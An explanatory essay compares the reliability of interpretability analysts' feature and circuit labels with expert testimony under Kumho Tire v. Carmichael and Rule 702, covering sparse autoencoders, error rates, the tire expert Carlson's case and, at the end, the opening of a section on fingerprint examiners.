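# Kumho Tire v. Carmichael and interpretability as skilled judgment

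## What interpretability analysts judge, and how a judge's reliability is measured

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and image recognition. Much of the work is reading. An analyst picks one small part of a language model's internal activity and reads the passages of text on which that part becomes active. If the passages contain "dogs", "tables" and "rivers", the analyst might label the part "plural nouns". A colleague who never saw the passages may later rely on that label in a study of how the model handles grammar or a report on whether the model is safe to release.

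The label an interpretability analyst assigns is an expert opinion, based largely on the analyst's own judgment. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that trial judges must check the reliability of experts who rely on skill and experience, as they do with scientists. People who use interpretability findings have no judge to do this for them, so they need to know what the analyst judged and how often that analyst gets such things right.

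### Features, dictionaries and circuits

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it and outputs a number called its activation. A feature is a neuron, or a weighted combination of neurons in one layer (a "direction"), that analysts take to represent something, such as plural nouns. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a family of neurons in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron to curves at a different angle.

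Other neurons are harder to interpret. One in the same network responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic. They attributed them to what they named superposition, in which the network spreads one feature over many neurons, presumably because it has more features to store than neurons.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo this mixing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. If x is the list of activations at one point in the model, the SAE approximates it as

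x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where each d is one direction in the dictionary, each f is a number, zero or positive, that gives the strength of that feature on the current word, and b is a constant. Training rewards a close match to x and, in the basic design, penalises active features, so that on any one word nearly all the f's are zero. The dictionary can run to millions of entries, and they come without names. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, adds that no general theorem yet shows the recovered features to be the unique and complete set of things the model represents.

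A person or a model therefore has to write each feature label, which is a short description of what the feature responds to. A label written by a language model is called an automated explanation, a term that also covers a model's descriptions of other components. Researchers give this work to language models because of its volume. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, a Northeastern University researcher, explained that neuroscientists can spend five years on a handful of neurons, while a computer scientist can record billions of signals in minutes and then has to sift them. "Analyst", below, means whoever makes the interpretive judgment, whether a person, a team or a language model.

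A circuit is a larger claim. It is a set of model components that, on the analyst's account, carry out one behavior together, each with a stated role. In InceptionV1 a car detector looks for wheels in the lower part of its field of view and for windows in the upper part. In language models analysts often search for circuits by activation patching. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The analyst runs it once on that prompt and once on a corrupted version that names the Colosseum, then repeats the corrupted run while overwriting the activity of one component, k, with its value from the first run. The score of the component is

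Δ(k) = F(patched run) − F(corrupted run)

where F is some measure of the original behavior, for instance how strongly the model favors "Paris" over "Rome". Analysts usually read a large score as evidence that k contributes. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, list ways for this to go wrong. A badly chosen corruption can push the network into states it never otherwise enters and produce spurious scores, and a change of F from raw output scores to probabilities can reverse the ranking of the components. High scores also leave open whether the circuit needs every part in it, which the analyst has to check by removing the parts one at a time.

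### Where the analyst chooses

None of these tools can determine what a feature means. The analyst begins by deciding which examples to view. The passages that activate a feature most strongly are the natural place to start, but weaker activations may follow a different pattern. *The Story So Far*, a popular account of the field, describes a feature that seemed to mean "God" but might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. An analyst who viewed only the strongest activations would have no reason to doubt the "God" label.

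Analysts also judge how broad a neuron's label should be. The best-known case is the cat-and-car neuron. In their 2020 essay, Olah and colleagues, including Nick Cammarata, thought it responded to whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and they rejected the idea that the three shared a subtle feature. In October 2026 Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, changed his mind and argued that cat faces and car fronts share a pointed, V-shaped contour. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he found that V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate the neuron, while rounded shapes push its activity the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that pool tables also make it fire, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not.

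One advantage of the new reading is that it leads to predictions about flames and snails that nobody would have drawn from the old one. But a broad enough label will fit almost any collection of images. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

The share of neurons that counts as interpretable depends heavily on that definition. In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates, according to Hindustan Times, that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The model did not change between the two figures, but the tools improved and the criterion may have changed too. Cammarata gives a still higher figure, roughly 90%, for a newer model, Qwen3-32B. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary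 on the dispute, notes that a rise from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. With a sample of 500, the 70% estimate has a margin of error of only about four percentage points either way, but that margin does not account for how strictly the analyst reads "one main meaning".

The analyst must also decide when to stop testing a label. To test their curve detectors, Olah and colleagues generated images that activate the neurons as strongly as possible, collected photographs that activate them, drew artificial curves, and rotated the photographs to see whether the neighboring detector took over. They also read the curve-finding procedure off the incoming weights, checked that later neurons used the output as expected, and set the weights of a replacement by hand. They still granted that a rare second kind of stimulus might also activate the neurons. For a dog-head detector higher up in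 the network, some of these checks became laborious, and they considered the generated images and the photographs alone to be quite a strong argument. Two labels in one catalogue can therefore rest on very different amounts of work, and the user may not see the difference.

Researchers use "research taste" to mean the intuitions that guide such decisions when no rule settles them. They mostly think people learn it through feedback, which takes hours or days for a single experiment and months or years for the choice of a problem. They warn newcomers that people tend to feel conviction before their intuitions are sound. Labeling features is a poor way to develop taste, because an analyst whose labels are never checked can write thousands of them without learning which were wrong. Errors can also compound. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a loop in which the choice of data biases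 the dictionary, people over-interpret its features when they label them, strong claims pass weak validation, and those claims influence the next choice of data.

### The Daubert factors and the measures of reliability

American law has a ready-made set of questions for expert evidence. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) the Supreme Court made federal trial judges the gatekeepers of scientific testimony and suggested what they might ask. The four Daubert factors are:

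- testing: whether anyone can test the expert's theory or technique, and has done so
- peer review and publication
- the rate of error, and the standards that control how experts apply the technique
- general acceptance among specialists in the field

The Court added that judges should not treat the factors as a definitive checklist. Peer review and general acceptance both reflect what other experts think, and a whole field can share a mistake. An error rate is different because measuring it requires ground truth, meaning correct answers known independently of the analyst being tested.

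Accuracy is how often an analyst's judgments match ground truth. Repeatability is how often the same analyst reaches the same judgment on the same material twice. Reproducibility is how often different analysts reach the same judgment on the same material. Repeatability and reproducibility need no ground truth, so they take less work to measure and are easy to mistake for accuracy.

An invented example shows how far apart they can lie. Someone builds a small network with ten features whose meaning they know. Five fire on any word that ends in the letter s, and five on any word with a capital letter. Three analysts look at the strongest examples, which happen to be plural nouns for the first five features and names of people for the rest. All three write "plural nouns" five times and "names of people" five times, and a month later they do it again. Repeatability and reproducibility are perfect.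 Accuracy is zero, because the first group of features also fires on "bus" and stays silent on "children", and the second group fires on "Monday". (A lenient scorer might give half marks for a near miss. How to score one is a further judgment, and it belongs to whoever designs the test.)

Raw agreement has another weakness, which is that people sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

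κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of items on which two analysts would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two analysts each sort 100 features into "clear meaning" and "no clear meaning", each calls 90 of them clear, and they agree on 84. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. If each had called only half of the features clear, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68. Kappa does not correct for errors that analysts share, as in the invented example, where any two of the three analysts have a kappa of exactly 1.

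Low repeatability or reproducibility can show that judgments are unreliable even without ground truth, though high values are not enough to show that they are reliable. If an item has one right answer and an analyst answers it differently on two occasions, at least one of the answers is wrong. An analyst who changes 20 of 100 answers on a second pass therefore has an average error rate of at least 10% over the two passes. The same arithmetic holds for two analysts who differ on 20 of the 100 items.

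### Three views of the work

Researchers disagree about what kind of activity interpretability is, and therefore about how to check it. In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that the field had no consensus on its objects of study, its methods or how to evaluate its results. Some researchers wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues proposed studying a network as biologists study an organism, through long and careful observation. They compared their tools to the early microscope, which they said languished for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen through one, and they noted that the discovery of cells was a qualitative result. More recently, in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic described looking for parts of a model that become active in some context and then switching them off to see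 whether the behavior stops, much as one would study a mouse.

This view does not exempt anybody from testing. Olah and colleagues held that claims about circuits should be falsifiable, so someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited. But they based their broader claim, that most neurons are understandable, on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons. That is experience-based expertise, meaning expert opinion that rests on practice and trained perception, with no formal procedure that others could follow to the same result. One of them now rejects a reading of the cat-and-car neuron that came out of those hours, which is a reason for some caution.

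Méloux and colleagues (2025) call for a stricter standard in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" brain regions using the standard analysis of the day, which did not correct for the number of comparisons. In a small test of the same kind, Méloux and colleagues ran 300 film-review sentences through a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing, and still found internal activity that correlated with whether a review was positive. They concede that this is an easy case, since the usual statistical correction removes the finding. Heap and colleagues, whom they cite, found a harder case for analysts, in which SAEs recover apparently interpretable features from random networks too. A label on such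 a feature cannot describe anything the network learned in training, even if it describes a real pattern in the text.

Their remedy is to treat an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network and to measure how well it answers questions about the network. Three choices define the task: a distribution μ of questions, a set of admissible explanations, and a measure D of the gap between two answers. The error of an explanation e is its average gap,

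L(e) = E[ D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q) ], with q drawn from μ.

The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest error. In the invented example, each question is whether the feature fires on a given word. If the questions cover only the strongest examples, "plural nouns" and "words ending in s" both have zero error, so the evidence favors neither. Once the questions include "bus" and "children", only the second label still has zero error. Méloux and colleagues argue that the most common interpretability tasks are not identifiable, in part because large networks often contain several mechanisms that could each produce the same behavior. Two analysts who describe different circuits may then both fit the evidence, so their disagreement doesn't prove that either was careless.

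They ask researchers to state the alternatives they tested, report uncertainty, present all the explanations that fit when none stands out, and compare each finding with what the same method returns on a scrambled network. Twenty scrambled versions are enough for a conventional significance test, because the smallest attainable p-value is then 1/21, just under 0.05. They admit that a researcher can still pick a task that favors a preferred explanation; their framework only requires the researcher to disclose the choice. They also exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses, so an analyst's hunch can suggest a hypothesis but cannot confirm it. If untested labels go into a catalogue that others rely on, the exemption defeats most of the framework's purpose.

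Lan and colleagues consider how an outsider can decide which findings to trust. They open with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism; a third later found both partly right. Experienced practitioners may spot flaws in an experiment informally, they write, but the field has no standard process for recording and comparing these observations. Much of that knowledge is in forum threads, chat servers and private messages. They propose a shared platform for replications, negative results and criticism, open to revision at any time, from which the community would distill guidelines for auditors. Some rough guidelines already exist. They call for evaluating on random or full data and reporting the failures, running the method on a scrambled baseline, and checking whether a feature fails to activate on cases that its label covers.

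One objection is that practical success should be proof enough. Part of the field has moved in that direction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described his team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to work it can test on concrete proxy tasks. Lan and colleagues reply that someone must still define success, for instance what counts as steering a model well. Méloux and colleagues add that a benchmark of usefulness, like any other benchmark, can produce spurious findings ("dead salmons") if it lacks a baseline.

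The platform remains a proposal. Its authors say that they have not yet gathered the active users it would depend on, and they warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigor. Of the Daubert factors, their guidelines would supply controlling standards and a longer-lasting form of peer review, but not an error rate. An auditor could confirm that an analyst looked at random examples and ran every baseline, and still not know how often that analyst's labels are wrong. Measuring that would require giving the analyst features with known answers and counting the mistakes.

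## Kumho Tire v. Carmichael: the tire expert and why he was excluded

Dennis Carlson, the expert witness in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael*, examined burst tires and relied on years of looking at tires to judge why they had failed. As far as the court record shows, nobody had ever counted his mistakes, and he did not know whether his earlier opinions had been right. The Supreme Court had to decide whether a trial judge could ask such an expert the same questions that judges ask scientists.

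### The accident and the four signs

On July 6, 1993, Patrick Carmichael was driving a used minivan through Alabama when the right rear tire blew out and the van overturned. The crash killed one passenger, Janice Horn, and injured the other seven people in the van. The Carmichaels sued the tire's maker, Kumho, and its distributor, with Carlson as their only expert. Under Alabama law, an accident alone does not prove a defect, and a plaintiff in a technical case ordinarily needs an expert.

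The tire was old, and most of its history was unknown. In *Carmichael v. Samyang Tires, Inc.*, the first ruling in the case, Chief Judge Butler (1996) wrote that Kumho made the tire early in 1988 and that neither side could find out who had mounted it or when. Carmichael bought the van with 88,997 miles on the odometer and drove it another 7,011. The tread had worn from at least 10/32 of an inch to 3/32 in some places and to nothing in others. A nail or screw had punctured the tire, and whoever repaired it had not filled the holes properly.

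The family's first expert, George Edwards, had examined and photographed the tire and blamed a defect. When Edwards fell ill, his employee Carlson took over and adopted Edwards's report "almost verbatim", as Butler put it. Carlson first saw the tire itself on the morning of his deposition, the sworn questioning before a trial.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Patrick Carmichael* (1999), Justice Stephen Breyer used Carlson's depositions to reconstruct his reasoning. A steel-belted radial tire has an inner body of layered cords called the carcass, with steel belts and then the tread on top. Heat and chemicals bond the parts together. The Court took it as given that the tread had separated from the carcass before the accident and that this separation caused the blowout. The parties disputed what caused the separation.

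Carlson considered two main candidates. One was a defect in design or manufacture. The other was overdeflection, which happens when a tire carries too much weight or too little air, so that it heats up and the bond between tread and carcass fails. Overdeflection severe enough to do this, he said, should leave physical signs:

- more tread wear on the shoulder of the tire than along its center
- a "bead groove", where the wire-reinforced edge of the tire has pushed too hard against the wheel
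- deterioration of the sidewalls, such as discoloration
- marks on the rim flange, the part of the wheel that rests against the side of the tire

If he found fewer than two of the four, and had no reason to suspect a rarer cause, he concluded that the tire was defective.

He found traces of all four signs on the Carmichaels' tire. The shoulder had worn somewhat more than the center, there was some bead groove and some discoloration, and the rim flange had a few marks. He judged all of them insignificant. For instance, the extra shoulder wear was mainly on one side, whereas he would have expected an overdeflected tire to wear abnormally on both. Badly filled punctures can also produce heat that leads to separation, but he ruled those out too and concluded by elimination that the tire had a defect. Butler, who reviewed some 520 pages of Carlson's depositions in the case, found no affirmative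 evidence of one.

To apply the two-sign rule, Carlson first had to judge which marks on the tire counted as signs. If faint traces counted, the tire had all four signs and the rule gave no reason to blame a defect; otherwise it had none. The court rulings mention no measurement by which he separated a significant groove or stain from an insignificant one, so his verdict depended on his sense of what was significant.

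Butler saw no inherent flaw in proof by elimination, as long as the method for eliminating the other causes is valid. How far to trust it depends on how often the expert overlooks abuse. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 of every 100 separated tires suffered abuse and 20 had defects, and that an expert recognizes all the defective ones but misses the abuse in a share m of the rest. When he says "defect", the probability that he is right is

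20 / (20 + 80m)

If m is 5%, he is right 83% of the time. If m is 25%, he is right only half the time, even though he classified 80 of the 100 tires correctly. Nobody knew Carlson's value of m.

### The trial court and the beekeeper

Kumho asked Judge Butler to exclude Carlson's testimony. Butler assumed that Carlson was qualified and went through the Daubert factors one at a time. Carlson could not name a test that would confirm or refute his inspection, and he thought that measuring adhesion in a tire that had been through an accident would give dubious results. He knew of no publication that discussed his method of analyzing failed tires. He did not know his error rate, and no evidence showed that anyone had checked in a laboratory whether his methods could distinguish overdeflected tires from defective ones. To show general acceptance, he relied on depositions he had read by other tire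 experts.

At Carlson's deposition, a lawyer suggested that everything came down to the subjective opinion of whoever examined the tire. Carlson answered that "it's subjective if you have the knowledge and experience to analyze those factors". He evidently meant this as a defense. An experienced examiner may well see things that others miss, but the court had no way to tell from Carlson's answer whether he could.

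The Carmichaels argued that Carlson's work was a "technical analysis", which the Daubert factors did not cover. Butler replied that it was at least an application of physics, chemistry and engineering. He excluded the testimony, and because the family had no other evidence of a defect, he dismissed the case without a trial.

The plaintiffs asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that he had applied the Daubert factors too rigidly. He agreed that the factors were only illustrative and that others might favor an expert, but he found none that favored Carlson. He also acknowledged that experts might widely accept visual inspection for some purposes, but he was concerned about how Carlson got from what he saw to his conclusion. According to the federal government's Supreme Court brief, *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (Waxman, Hunger and colleagues), the judge stressed that he had decided only that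 the conclusion lacked a methodological foundation, not whether it was valid. The ruling therefore leaves open whether the tire was defective.

The Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals reversed. In *Carmichael v. Samyang Tire, Inc.*, Judge Birch (1997) limited Daubert to experts who apply scientific principles and exempted those who rely on "skill- or experience-based observation". He borrowed an illustration from another appeals court, in which a party who wants to explain to a jury how a bumblebee flies might call an aeronautical engineer, even one who has never seen a bumblebee. A party who wants to prove that bumblebees always take off into the wind could call a beekeeper who has no scientific training but has watched a great many of them. Birch thought Carlson was like the beekeeper, and he added the example of a mechanic who can tell from the burns on a spark plug whether it wore out normally,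 without knowing the chemistry of combustion.

The exemption covered only the Daubert factors, which the trial judge could no longer use to reach his decision. Birch still required him to decide whether Carlson's testimony was reliable enough to help a jury. Birch called some of the criticisms potentially troubling, including that Carlson had given an opinion before inspecting the tire, and noted that many of the criticisms might also apply to the manufacturer's own expert.

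The beekeeper example has a problem, because the claim that bees always take off into the wind is easy to check. Someone can stand by a hive with a wind vane and count. Waxman and colleagues made a similar point about the mechanic. Some repair manuals illustrate and explain patterns of spark-plug wear, and a judge could ask whether these manuals, or industry tests, supported the mechanic's reading. Their brief also argued that scientists reason from observation as well as from general principles, so relying on observation does not put an expert outside science.

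### The Supreme Court's reasons

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the Eleventh Circuit on March 23, 1999. All nine justices agreed on the legal principles, which Breyer set out.

Breyer began with Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert testimony in federal courts. The rule then covered "scientific, technical, or other specialized knowledge". In his reading, the word "knowledge" sets the standard of reliability, and the adjectives only describe the kinds of knowledge that may meet it. This fits the drafters' intentions. In a note reprinted in the U.S. Code (2023), they wrote that the rule covered physicians and physicists but also "skilled" witnesses, such as landowners testifying about land values.

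His second reason was that experts of every kind may give opinions even about events they did not observe, which other witnesses may not do. The law allows this on the assumption that an expert's opinion has a reliable basis in the knowledge and experience of the expert's discipline, so that assumption has to hold for every kind of expert.

The third reason was that judges would struggle to apply a rule that separated scientific experts from other experts, because engineering depends on science, and science depends on observation and well-made machinery. Breyer also thought the distinction was unnecessary. An expert's knowledge is usually foreign to the jurors whatever its source, and a judge's check on its reliability can help them evaluate it.

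Breyer held for the Court that a judge *may* consider the Daubert factors for an engineering expert where they are reasonable measures of reliability, but he did not make them compulsory. He refused to rule any factor in or out for a whole category of experts. For example, a sound scientific claim may lack peer review because its application never interested another scientist, while a judge may ask how often an engineer's experience-based method has produced wrong results.

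Breyer's example of pure skill was a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odors at a sniff. He wrote that a judge might usefully ask whether others in the field would accept the tester's preparation. This is an oddly indirect question, since somebody could hand the tester unmarked bottles and count the right answers without any theory of smell. A visual skill can be tested the same way if somebody else knows the answers. Asking about preparation makes more sense as a substitute when nobody has run such a test.

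The Court said the judge's check is meant to ensure that an expert brings to the courtroom "the same level of intellectual rigor" as experts in the field bring to their ordinary work, whether the testimony rests on professional studies or personal experience. Waxman and colleagues had said more concretely that a witness like Carlson must explain, step by step, how his experience reliably leads to his conclusion.

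Trial judges have wide discretion in how they assess an expert's reliability and in what they conclude, and appeals courts may overturn them only for abusing it. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justices Sandra Day O'Connor and Clarence Thomas, agreed but wrote that judges may choose only among reasonable ways to exclude bad expertise, and may not abandon the task or do it inadequately. He added that although the Daubert factors were not "holy writ", failing to apply one of them could be unreasonable in a particular case.

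### What counted against Carlson

Breyer, writing for the Court, did not question Carlson's qualifications, which included a master's degree in mechanical engineering and ten years at Michelin. He also accepted that qualified experts can often detect abuse by looking at a tire and feeling it. The issue was whether Carlson could reliably determine why *this* tire had separated. The tire was bald in places, had badly repaired punctures, and showed some of the marks that Carlson himself associated with abuse.

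In his best-known point, Breyer noted that Carlson could not say whether the tire had traveled more than 10,000 miles, or 20,000, or even 50,000, yet based his conclusion on small differences in wear between the tire's shoulder and center. Breyer thought the trial judge could reasonably doubt that an inspection too imprecise to estimate mileage was precise enough to interpret those differences. The argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because someone who estimates mileage poorly might still be good at comparing wear. Total mileage is hard to infer from tread because wear also depends on the roads and the driver, while comparing two parts of the same tire avoids much of that problem. But Carlson had no test results for the kind of comparison he made, so the judge had to rely on whatever related evidence there was.

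Other parts of the record were more damaging. When lawyers asked Carlson how he could tell an overdeflected tire from one that only looked overdeflected, he repeatedly cited the "subjectiveness" of his analysis. He testified that most tires have some bead groove and that, to know whether a suspicious groove was abnormal, he would ideally look at many similar tires, which he had not done. He based his initial conclusions on photographs and later inspected the tire for only a few hours.

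Carlson had earlier given a different reason, in a signed report that preceded his first deposition. He wrote that the rim flange impressions were normal, and concluded from this that the tire had not been overloaded or underinflated. He relied on that one sign and did not mention a two-out-of-four rule. The same report put the remaining tread at 3/32 of an inch, but the opposing expert's measurements ranged from 0.5/32 to 4/32 and apparently showed more wear along both shoulders than along the center. Carlson had said he would expect overdeflection to cause wear on both shoulders.

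Finally, the U.S. Supreme Court found no indication in the record that other experts used the two-sign test, or that they normally drew such fine distinctions about the symmetry of shoulder wear. Breyer cited a 1997 conference paper on grooving and rim-flange abrasion as indicators of overdeflection, so some of the signs had been covered in published work, but nobody had produced a paper validating Carlson's way of combining them. Breyer added that no one had even argued that Carlson, if he still worked for Michelin, would have reported a similar tire to his employer as defective on the same grounds. This is a practical application of the "intellectual rigor" test. A tire company bears the consequences when it misdiagnoses its own failures, so if an argument would not persuade the company, it is doubtful that a jury should hear it.

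The case against Carlson rested on several problems taken together. The shortage of comparison tires and his change of reasons seem the most important, because both bear directly on how he reached this judgment. The problems show that nobody, including Carlson, had good grounds for saying he was right about the tire, though none of them proves he was wrong.

Justice John Paul Stevens did not join this part of the opinion. He accepted the legal principles but would have sent the case back to the Eleventh Circuit. He wrote that the Court had agreed to decide only whether a judge may use the Daubert factors, and that the appeals court could study the record more efficiently than nine justices. He did not claim that Carlson's testimony was reliable.

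### The same expert under the revised rule

Rule 702 was amended in 2000 in response to *Daubert* and the cases that followed. The amendment required that testimony rest on sufficient facts or data, that it be the product of reliable principles and methods, and that the expert have applied them reliably to the case. Under the committee note, a witness who relies mainly on experience must explain how that experience leads to the conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis for the opinion, and how it applies to the facts. The committee did not expect judges to exclude most experts. In another tire case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky quoted the committee's remark that rejection of expert testimony had been "the exception rather than the rule".

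Carlson continued to testify, and his later cases show how much depends on the particular opinion. In *Davenport v. Goodyear Dunlop Tires North America LTD et al*, Goodyear tried to exclude nine of his opinions about a tire on a Ford Explorer. Judge Childs (2018) admitted several, including his opinion that the tire should have had a full nylon layer over its steel belts, which he supported with industry publications and the testimony of Goodyear's own engineers. She also let him testify about how overdeflection affects tires in general. But she excluded his opinion that this tire had not been overdeflected, because he had no figures for the weight of the vehicle or its passengers and no record of the tire's pressure.

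The line is hard to draw consistently. Childs admitted Carlson's opinion that the pressure had been above 20 pounds per square inch just before the accident. He supported it with calculations about Explorers, but in his deposition he also cited the lack of any sign of overloading on the tire. She considered much the same reading of the tire too poorly supported when he offered it as an opinion about overdeflection. When Goodyear pointed out that another court had excluded one of Carlson's opinions, Childs answered that the issue was his work and method in the case before her.

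Three years later Judge Riggs (2021), in *Martinez et al v. Continental Tire The Americas, LLC*, admitted Carlson's testimony about another separated tread. This time Carlson identified a thin inner liner, a crack in the liner, and marks in the rubber that indicated poor adhesion, rather than inferring a defect merely from a lack of abuse. He measured the liner at 0.046 inches, considered 0.064 adequate, and cited studies on the effects of a thin liner. To rule out abuse, he used service records as well as his inspection. The tire was an original spare with only 19,000 miles of service, and someone had checked it on the morning of the crash. Riggs found nothing to suggest that the method resembled the one in *Kumho Tire*.

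By then, courts had admitted Carlson as an expert in about 48 cases since the Supreme Court's decision, a figure Riggs took from his affidavit. Many judges had therefore found his methods acceptable, but the admissions don't establish that his conclusions were correct or how often he was wrong. Riggs counted the Daubert factors of testing, peer review and general acceptance in Carlson's favor.

The latest change to Rule 702 took effect on December 1, 2023. According to *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, an insider's account, the change began with a 2016 phone call from Eric Lander, who was working on a review of forensic testimony for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He wanted a committee note with standards to keep such testimony valid and free of overstatement. The committee could write a note only as part of an amendment.

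Carlton Fields' *Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 Take Effect in December 2023* describes two changes to the rule. The party that offers an expert must now show the court that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony meets the rule's requirements. The opinion must also reflect a reliable application of the expert's methods to the facts. Bloomberg Law's *Expert Evidence Rule Will Be Tool to Improve Scientific Testimony* explains that the burden of proof was not new, but many courts had been avoiding it by admitting the testimony and leaving the jury to weigh doubts about the expert's basis and application.

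The amendment settles who has to prove reliability but does not specify how reliable an expert must be. "More likely than not" describes how sure the judge must be that the requirements are met. Neither Rule 702 nor the *Kumho Tire* opinion sets a maximum error rate.

### Whether a weak field can set its own standard

If "the same level of intellectual rigor" means the ordinary practice of the expert's field, an expert from a field with low standards can easily satisfy it. An astrologer who prepares a horoscope for a trial as carefully as for a paying client would meet the standard. Waxman and colleagues made the problem a little worse by quoting an appeals court's remark that the measure of rigor varies with the field of expertise.

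Breyer wrote that general acceptance does not help show that testimony is reliable when the discipline itself lacks reliability, as with the generally accepted principles of astrology or necromancy. A judge can therefore reject a whole field, however careful its practitioners are. In principle, this answers the objection, because an expert's rigor counts only if the field is sound.

Breyer's example of necromancy gives judges little practical help, because they would reject necromancy without the Supreme Court's guidance. The difficult case is a field with training courses, journals, experienced practitioners and a good reputation, in which nobody has measured how often the practitioners are right. Breyer did not explain how to recognize that such a field is unreliable. The comparison with Michelin helps where practitioners do similar work for people who lose money when they are wrong. It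 helps less where mistakes are rarely discovered, as is mostly the case in interpretability, where a wrong feature label rarely causes anyone an obvious loss.

The more useful reply is elsewhere in the opinion, where Breyer allowed judges to ask even an experience-based expert how often the method has produced wrong results. The members of a field cannot lower that standard by agreeing among themselves. But judges don't always have to ask, and an appeals court will usually defer to a judge who relied on something else. So the objection succeeds against "intellectual rigor" as a standard on its own, but not against the opinion as a whole if the judge uses the powers it grants. People who rely on interpretability findings are not bound by a rule of deference, and they can insist on an error rate wherever one can be obtained.

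### Questions to ask of an analyst

The opinion yields six questions that apply as well to a feature label or a circuit as to a tire.

- What exactly did the analyst conclude about this item, and does the evidence of reliability concern that kind of conclusion or only the field in general?
- How often has this analyst, using this method, been wrong on items with known answers?
- Can the analyst explain what separates a real case from one that merely looks like it, and make distinctions that fine?
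- How many similar items has the analyst examined, including normal ones?
- Did the analyst give the same reasons at the start as when someone challenged the conclusion?
- Do other specialists use the method in work where a mistake would cost them something, and does anything besides their agreement show that it works?

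## Fingerprint examiners: how the reliability of a practiced skill was measured

Fingerprint examiners, like the tire expert in *Kumho Tire*, study physical marks closely and reach conclusions based on training and experience. For most of a century, American courts accepted those conclusions with little question. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* cites past claims that the skill was "infallible", or had a "zero error rate" as long as an experienced examiner applied the method properly. Researchers have since given examiners thousands of pairs of prints with known answers and counted the mistakes.

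### What an examiner does

A latent print is a mark that a finger leaves by accident, such as on a door frame. The examiner compares it with an exemplar, a print taken from a known person under controlled conditions. In *United States of America v. Carlos Ivan Llera Plaza* (2002), Judge Louis Pollak cited testimony that the average latent print is about a fifth the size of a full exemplar. Latent prints may also be smudged or overlap other prints. A computer can search a database for the exemplars that most resemble the latent print. The search may find the right person, but it also turns up strangers with unusually similar prints, which makes a false match more likely.

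The standard procedure has four steps, abbreviated to ACE-V:

- Analysis: the examiner studies the latent print by itself, looks for signs of distortion, and decides whether it has enough detail to be worth comparing.
- Comparison: starting from an area that both prints show, the examiner checks the overall pattern, then the paths of the ridges and the points where they end or fork, and then, if the print is clear enough, details such as sweat pores.
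- Evaluation: the examiner decides that the prints came from the same finger (an identification), that they came from different fingers (an exclusion), or that the evidence is inconclusive.
- Verification: a second examiner repeats the work, usually knowing what the first one decided.

David Ashbaugh, a fingerprint specialist with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police whose testimony Pollak quoted, said that examiners first ask whether the prints agree, and then whether they share enough distinctive detail to single out one person. He called the final decision subjective. Some jurisdictions required a minimum number of matching ridge points, but the FBI had dropped its minimum in the late 1940s. Its examiners weigh the number of matching points against the clarity of the print, so a few points may be enough if the print is very sharp.

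### Two rulings by the same judge

Three defendants facing drug and murder charges in Philadelphia asked Pollak to exclude the government's fingerprint examiners. On January 7, 2002, Pollak ruled partly in their favor. He accepted as beyond reasonable dispute that each person's fingerprints are unique and permanent. The remaining question was whether an examiner can reliably match a fragment of a print to its source, and he found that ACE-V did badly on most of the Daubert factors.

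The government argued that a hundred years of litigation had tested the method. Pollak answered that if courtroom testing counted, judges would have nothing left to check before the jury heard the evidence. He also rejected the claim that verification was a form of peer review, because a second subjective opinion does little to make the first scientific. Examiners generally accepted ACE-V, but he thought this could not make up for the other gaps.

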